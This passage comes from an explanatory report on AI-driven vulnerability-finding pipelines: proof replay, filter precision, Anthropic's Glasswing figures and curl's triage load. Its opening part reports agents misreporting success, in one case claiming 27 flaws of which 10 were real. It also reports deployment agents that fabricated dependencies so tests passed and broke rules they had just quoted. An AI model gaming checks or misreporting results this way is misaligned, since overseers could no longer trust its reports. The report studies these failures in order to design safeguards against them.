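The safeguards remove these opportunities. RECEIPT, the team's system, discards everything the agent changed while exploring and replays the proof in a fresh copy of the original application. The attacker's part of the proof can send web requests but cannot access the server's files or database. The victim's part can only perform ordinary actions such as clicking and typing. RECEIPT also changes the passwords of more privileged accounts, so the attacker's part can't use any that the agent learned earlier.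 The browser accepts a run only if the script returns a random token generated for that attempt.

Agents also misreport results without altering anything. In a separate test on 50 applications, the agent that judged its own work reported 27 flaws, of which 10 were real. It had often fetched a page with a tool that doesn't run scripts, found its own text in the page and reported success. RECEIPT reported 30 flaws in the same applications, and the team confirmed all 30 by hand.

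*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that had to get software running. They wrote their own replacements for missing components, and the tests then passed. Telling them not to do this reduced it but did not stop it, and some agents broke rules they had just quoted. A proof of concept therefore has to be rerun from the original source with the real components, and the rerun has to record which code failed.

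### A failed attempt does not show that the code is safe

Some flaws appear only when events happen in a particular order. If such a flaw appears in 1% of runs, 100 independent runs have a 37% chance of missing it. In a simpler case at AIxCC, a flaw planted in systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, caused a crash only on the second execution. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some teams' systems ran it only once, got no crash and discarded a valid proof.

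A test can also use the wrong detector. A planted flaw in the video decoder dav1d made a number overflow. AddressSanitizer doesn't detect that, so the teams needed another detector, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer. Several teams had included it, but only one handled the flaw correctly.

Other flaws need hardware or outside services that the test environment lacks. An emulator may never trigger a bug in the driver for a rare network card, for example. Shakevsky and colleagues say that hardware and third-party logins are hard to simulate, and warn that a poor simulation can produce both false positives and false negatives.

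Cryptography can make a crash hard for a model to produce, as it did with two planted flaws in curl that no team triggered. The input had to go through several exact transformations, such as encryption followed by encoding, and a single mistake would spoil it. Other cryptographic flaws cause no crash. If the lamp shop creates password-reset codes that an attacker can predict, every reset works normally and a memory-error detector finds nothing.

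Authorisation flaws don't cause crashes either, and both tests and analysers can reveal them only if somebody has stated the access rule. Antiproof has a challenge for attacks that bypass a login. According to the paper, it checks for access without any login, so it would miss a customer who logs in properly and then opens somebody else's order.

A model can sometimes recognise a flaw that it can't trigger. In AIxCC, three teams fixed overflows in the program shadowsocks for which they had no crashing input. The same mistake appeared in five places in one function, and some systems recognised the pattern and fixed every instance.

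### What a strict rule costs

RECEIPT accepts only findings with a valid proof. On 45 applications with a published cross-site scripting flaw, it found that flaw in 16, a different one in 6 and nothing in 23. The rule didn't cause all of those misses, because in some cases the agent never flagged the vulnerable code as suspicious.

AnyPoC's results give a better idea of what the rule itself costs, because every system in that test received the reports ready-made. On true reports that other people had submitted, AnyPoC with GPT-5.2-Codex produced a valid proof for 26 of 48, an invalid one for 1 and none for 21. It also "proved" 1 of 48 false reports. If those rates held for 1,000 reports of which 50 were true, the result would be roughly this:

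| | True reports | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proof | 27 | 0 |
| Invalid proof | 1 | 20 |
| No proof | 22 | 930 |

About 5% of all the reports are true, compared with almost 60% of those with a proof, so checking for a proof saves people a lot of reading. (The estimate of 20 false reports with a proof is very rough, because it rests on a single mistake in the test.) Only about 2% of the reports without a proof are true, so discarding any one of them is nearly always right. But discarding them all would lose 22 of the 50 real bugs, and those would tend to be the hardest to trigger.

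## What do layered pipelines achieve, and what is left for people?

A layered pipeline puts each finding through several checks before it reaches the people who fix the code. By November 2026, outside security firms had judged 94% of the findings they reviewed from Anthropic's pipeline to be valid, meaning that a defect existed. The pipeline was much less reliable at judging how serious the defects were. People still decide which defects are vulnerabilities and how urgent they are, and they can't keep up with the number of findings.

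### What two filters keep and lose

Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, of which 300 are real. A second model reads each report and lets through 90% of the real ones and 30% of the false ones. A test that has to reproduce the flaw then lets through 70% of the remaining real ones and 5% of the remaining false ones.

| | Real | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the search | 300 | 700 | 30% |
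| After the model's review | 270 | 210 | 56% |
| After the test | 189 | about 10 | 95% |

At the end of the pipeline, people receive about 200 reports, nearly all of them correct. But the pipeline has also discarded 111 real flaws, 30 in the review and 81 in the test.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much time reviewers have. A team that can read 200 reports would find about 60 real flaws by picking at random from the 1,000, and 189 by reading the reports the pipeline keeps. A team that can read all 1,000 would find more real flaws without the filters.

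Each filter multiplies the odds that a finding is real:

odds after = odds before × (share of real findings kept / share of false findings kept).

Here the odds that a candidate is real start at 3 to 7. The review multiplies them by 3 (0.90/0.30) and the test by 14 (0.70/0.05), which gives 18 to 1, or 95% precision. If only 30 of the 1,000 candidates were real, the same filters would give about 57%. Precision drops when real flaws are rare, as it does with a single model.

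The two filters would leave the same 200 reports in either order, but the test runs 480 times if the review comes first and 1,000 times if it doesn't. It therefore makes sense to start with the check that uses fewer resources per report.

Real pipelines can filter even more heavily. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, about 95% of the findings never reached a maintainer. This saved maintainers a lot of reading, but the figure doesn't show how many of the rejected findings were real flaws.

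### Filters that share a mistake

The multiplication works only if the filters make unrelated mistakes. Suppose 70 of the 210 false findings that survive the review come from a misreading the model makes every time, like its misreading of the dummy database function in Snyk's test. If the next filter is the same model instead of a test, it keeps all 70, plus 5% of the other 140. That leaves 77 false findings alongside the 189 real ones, so precision is 71% instead of 95%.

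A third pass by the same model would discard another 30% of the real findings but hardly any of the 70 false ones, so precision would fall to 65%.

Semgrep's *Comparing Open-Source AI Code Security Harnesses* (2026) reviews free tools that build such pipelines. Almost all the tools that combine a static analyser with a model separate finding vulnerabilities from checking them, and many use different models for the two tasks. Several have a second agent try to disprove each finding. Semgrep considers this a good way to raise accuracy, especially if the second agent uses a different model, but gives no measurements of how much using a different model helps.

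A different model also isn't necessarily an independent one. By default, Visa's pipeline searches with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and validates with Claude Opus 4.8. Snyk's dummy function misled every Sonnet and Opus version in its test, so a pair like this could well let the same mistake through. (A language model wrote the article's descriptions of individual tools, so the details deserve a check before anyone relies on them.)

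### Anthropic's pipeline

Anthropic searches open-source software with Claude Mythos Preview and other Claude models and publishes running totals of the results. The work grew out of Project Glasswing, which the company launched in April 2026 and runs with about 50 partner organisations. A finding can go through four stages:

1. **Search.** Claude looks through a project and records each distinct crash or suspected vulnerability as a candidate.
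2. **Review by a second agent.** Semgrep's version of a tool that Anthropic released for C and C++ shows how this can work. A crash counts only if it happens in three runs out of three, and an independent agent then has to confirm it in a fresh environment. Another model removes duplicates.
3. **Review by people.** One of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw, decides whether it is real and rates its severity again.
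4. **Report.** The firm writes up the confirmed flaw for the project's maintainers, after a check for existing fixes.

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's dashboard gave these totals:

| | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by the firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
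| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The 94.2% covers only about one candidate in six, and that sample isn't random, because Anthropic gives priority to findings rated critical or high severity. The rate among the other 31,590 could be higher or lower. The share of all candidates that are real could range from 16%, if all of those were false, to 99%, if all were valid. Neither extreme is plausible, but the dashboard's figures alone can't narrow the range.

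Anthropic counts duplicates and flaws that a project is unlikely to fix as valid, so its 6,009 valid findings represent fewer than 6,009 separate new vulnerabilities. The company describes the figure as only one indication of impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, although patches take much longer to appear.

The firms disagreed with Claude about severity far more often than about whether a flaw existed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, covers 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. The reviewers, in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, judged 1,587 (90.6%) valid and 1,094 (62.4%) both valid and high or critical. They therefore considered the rating too high for nearly a third of the valid findings.

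Anthropic then applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 candidates rated high or critical, and estimated that nearly 3,900 would prove to be that serious. This assumes that the 4,450 unreviewed candidates were similar to the reviewed ones.

### VulnCheck's objections

The most persistent public critic of these figures is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities and which of them attackers use. Garrity works mainly from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Most entries stay encoded until maintainers have had time to fix the flaw.

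The best-supported objection is that Claude rates findings as more severe than maintainers do. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the findings rated by both. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The real gap may be wider, because maintainers typically give ratings in published security advisories. Findings they treat as ordinary bugs get no advisory and are left out of the comparison.

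Garrity's reading of the duplicates is less convincing. Anthropic's ledger marks a finding as a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that the ledger had 2 duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. Garrity had warned that other people would find and fix flaws while Anthropic sat on its reports, and takes the increase as confirmation. The increase instead shows that Claude often reported one bug several times, and that Anthropic was late to notice.

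That is still a weakness, since the duplicates make up more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries. There is also some evidence for Garrity's original warning. In September, 18 of the findings whose details were public had received a patch before Anthropic reported them.

VulnCheck also finds it odd that the share of valid findings rose from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. Most of this has an ordinary explanation. Duplicates count as valid, and the 419 withdrawals include entries that Anthropic replaced after an edit, so not all of them are admitted mistakes. If the May figures for high and critical findings are a fair guide to the early reviews, about 96% of the later findings would have to be valid for the overall share to reach 94.2%. Better models or a change in which findings went to the firms could have produced that rate.

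The last complaint is that maintainers have fixed few of the findings. VulnCheck counts 217 ledger entries marked as fixed. The dashboard, which also covers entries without public details, shows 629 patches, but that is still only 12% of the reported findings. The low number mostly reflects how busy the maintainers are. By May, several had told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. This makes the low number weak evidence that the findings are false, but most of them have not yet made any software safer.

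### Codex Security and Okta

OpenAI's Codex Security has similar layers and ranks the findings that remain after its isolated tests by severity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security* reports that customers can also set up an environment for their project, and the service then tests findings against the running system.

According to Techzine's *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to detect vulnerabilities in AI code*, Codex Security logs the findings that failed its test so developers can check them for real vulnerabilities. In the example with 1,000 candidates, such a log would contain 81 real flaws and about 200 false ones. That is roughly the mix the search started with, so a team with spare time would find the log worth reading.

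OpenAI reports that during the beta test, the rate of findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90%, the false positive rate fell by more than half, and in one case scans of the same repository produced 84% less noise. It gives no starting values, so the false positive rate may have fallen, for example, from 80% to below 40% or from 10% to below 5%. Outsiders can't easily find the starting values, because OpenAI published the code of the command-line tool in July 2026 but restricted access to the scanner (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*).

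The drop in exaggerated severity still suggests that better instructions or context can correct some of the overrating. Garrity suspects the same is true of Claude's ratings, which may come from a generic prompt that no severity expert has worked on.

*Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models*, by Guillardoy and Nickels, describes four pipelines at Okta, which makes login software for companies. Each pipeline ran on both GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview and Mythos Preview, across hundreds of repositories. One had eight steps and went back up to three times to search code it had not covered. Another started with two scanners side by side and ended with four parallel rounds of checking. Each step was a separate session that received only selected files from the step before, because agents tend to make worse decisions when their prompts fill up.

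Okta used eight combinations of pipeline and model, accepting that this would produce duplicates and more false positives. It found that different sequences of steps tended to detect different types of vulnerability.

People had a larger role in Okta's scans than in Anthropic's search. Only humans triaged findings that might deserve a CVE number. For the rest, agents gave a verdict and a person checked it. Okta also recorded every session, so an expert who noticed something promising mid-scan could reopen the session at that step and steer the agent from there. Some of the agents' false findings led to real flaws when an expert pushed the agent further in the same area.

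Guillardoy and Nickels conclude that experts and agents got the best results by working together. They give no error rates and no comparison with agents working alone, so their conclusion is an informed impression rather than a measurement. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare's security team found about 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers.

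### curl's verdict on 45 unreviewed reports

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, the service that later sent curl its 45 reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes it as a fast track for projects that want findings as soon as the models produce them, without human review.

In an early test, penetration testers, professionals who break into systems with the owners' permission, assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from 48 projects. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid.

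In November, by contrast, the curl maintainers confirmed only 5 of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. The scanner was therefore right in 11% of the reports if only vulnerabilities count as correct findings, and in 91% if ordinary bugs count too. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they label bugs as vulnerabilities far too often.

Anthropic's 94.2% figure includes real bugs that fall outside a project's threat model. VulnCheck cast doubt on it using an unfinished count from curl, in which 19 of 34 reports had already been judged not to be vulnerabilities. By Anthropic's looser standard, about 91% of curl's batch would count, so the two results hardly conflict. It would be as wrong to tell a maintainer that 94% of the reports will be vulnerabilities the project has to announce as it is to treat curl's count as evidence against Anthropic's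 figure.

The 11% is probably lower than the scanner would achieve elsewhere, for three reasons. First, Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 findings low and one medium, whereas the outside firms mostly see findings with higher ratings. Second, curl had raised its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, so a few months earlier it might have accepted some of the 36 bugs as vulnerabilities. Third, Stenberg notes that curl's code has been searched unusually thoroughly, with 35 published CVEs from AISLE's work alone, so few serious flaws may be left.

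The stricter requirements are unlikely to explain the whole result. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received were ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of this batch. The scanner did separate vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs, listing another 23 findings as ordinary bugs from the start, but it classified many more findings as vulnerabilities than the maintainers did.

Accuracy about defects seems to have improved since spring, though the early sample is tiny. Garrity recalls that curl's maintainers had received five findings from Mythos by May, of which one was a vulnerability, one was a bug and three were false positives. Two of those five were real defects, compared with 41 of 45 in November.

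### What people still decide

Whether a defect is a vulnerability or only a bug depends on the project's threat model, specifically on whom the project trusts, as with the lamp shop's maintenance script. A language model that reads only the code has to guess whom that is.

People don't have to repeat this decision for every report. Projects that join OSS Scanner can specify which inputs to treat as malicious, what to test and how to rate severity, and a model can apply those rules. People still have to write the rules and notice when a report doesn't fit them.

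**Severity.** Okta's engineers regularly lowered the models' severity ratings because the models had made wrong assumptions about the real system. A model might assume, for example, that anyone on the internet could reach code that Okta had not exposed. At curl, the maintainers work out with the reporter what triggers a flaw and what it can lead to before they settle on a rating. Stenberg points out that human reporters are also bad at judging severity.

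Duplicate reports can describe one flaw in different words or at different lines, and a simple comparison of crash locations can mislead. One finding on Anthropic's dashboard, in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, has a title that places an overflow at line 827 of `sanitizer_common_interceptors.inc`. That file belongs to the memory-error detector, not to FreeRDP. The line is where the detector detected the error, and it could report many unrelated overflows there.

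One finding can also contain several flaws. A finding in the operating system FreeBSD combines a use-after-free with a second memory error to give a local user more privileges, and received two CVE numbers. Somebody who knows the code has to decide whether such a report describes one problem or two.

Duplicate reports have become more common at curl, partly because several people run the same tools on the same code. A maintainer has to read each duplicate closely enough to recognise that it repeats an earlier report.

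Many of the OSS Scanner reports to curl came with a suggested patch. Some patches were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to work through a long report and write the fix themselves. Two weeks after the batch arrived, 11 of the bugs were still open.

### What triage costs

Slides from a talk by Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, include an example from Contrast Security. A scan of an application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 in model fees and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them all at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours, about a year's work for one engineer, and cost $128,000. That is about 400 times the cost of the scan, and it doesn't include fixing any flaws.

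Contrast Security sells a different approach, so it has a reason to choose a discouraging example. No sensible team would review 3,560 raw findings by hand. Filters like those at the beginning of this section would leave about one in five, which would take about 355 hours to review.

But 30 minutes is optimistic for a difficult report, which takes hours to days at curl. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes a security team of seven experienced maintainers, several of whom usually work on the same report. They try to understand the claim, run any code that comes with it and question the reporter. Once they have confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick.

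Better reports have not made assessment easier for maintainers. They could dismiss many of the fabricated reports of 2024 and 2025 after finding that a function didn't exist. A report about a real defect needs a proper assessment, even if the defect turns out to be an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability. A filter that removes only obvious nonsense therefore saves less time than one would expect from the number of reports it removes.

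The number of reports curl receives has also grown roughly twentyfold, from three or four a week in September 2025 to about ten a day during a stretch in October 2026, when sorting them out took up most of Stenberg's week, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

curl responded by changing its rules. Since October 26, reporters have had to file anything of low or medium severity as a public issue, and only high and critical reports stay private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls the change part of a survival strategy. Over 90% of past submissions quickly proved to be below high severity, so most of the work can now happen in public, where anyone can help with it. Attackers can read the same issues before a fix is out, which is presumably why the rule stops at medium.

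Anthropic has the same bottleneck with paid reviewers. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported totals of over 29,000 candidates and about 6,000 reviews in early October. By November 2, the totals had grown by almost 9,000 candidates but only a few hundred reviews. OSS Scanner avoids this queue by leaving triage to the maintainers, many of them volunteers. Anthropic recommends it only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

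Not every maintainer minds the arrangement. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's were now as good as those from people and sometimes better. An engineer can verify a report right away if it includes a working exploit. The 45 curl reports also came with programs to reproduce the problems, but the maintainers still needed several days to reach their first verdicts because they had to decide whether each defect was a vulnerability.
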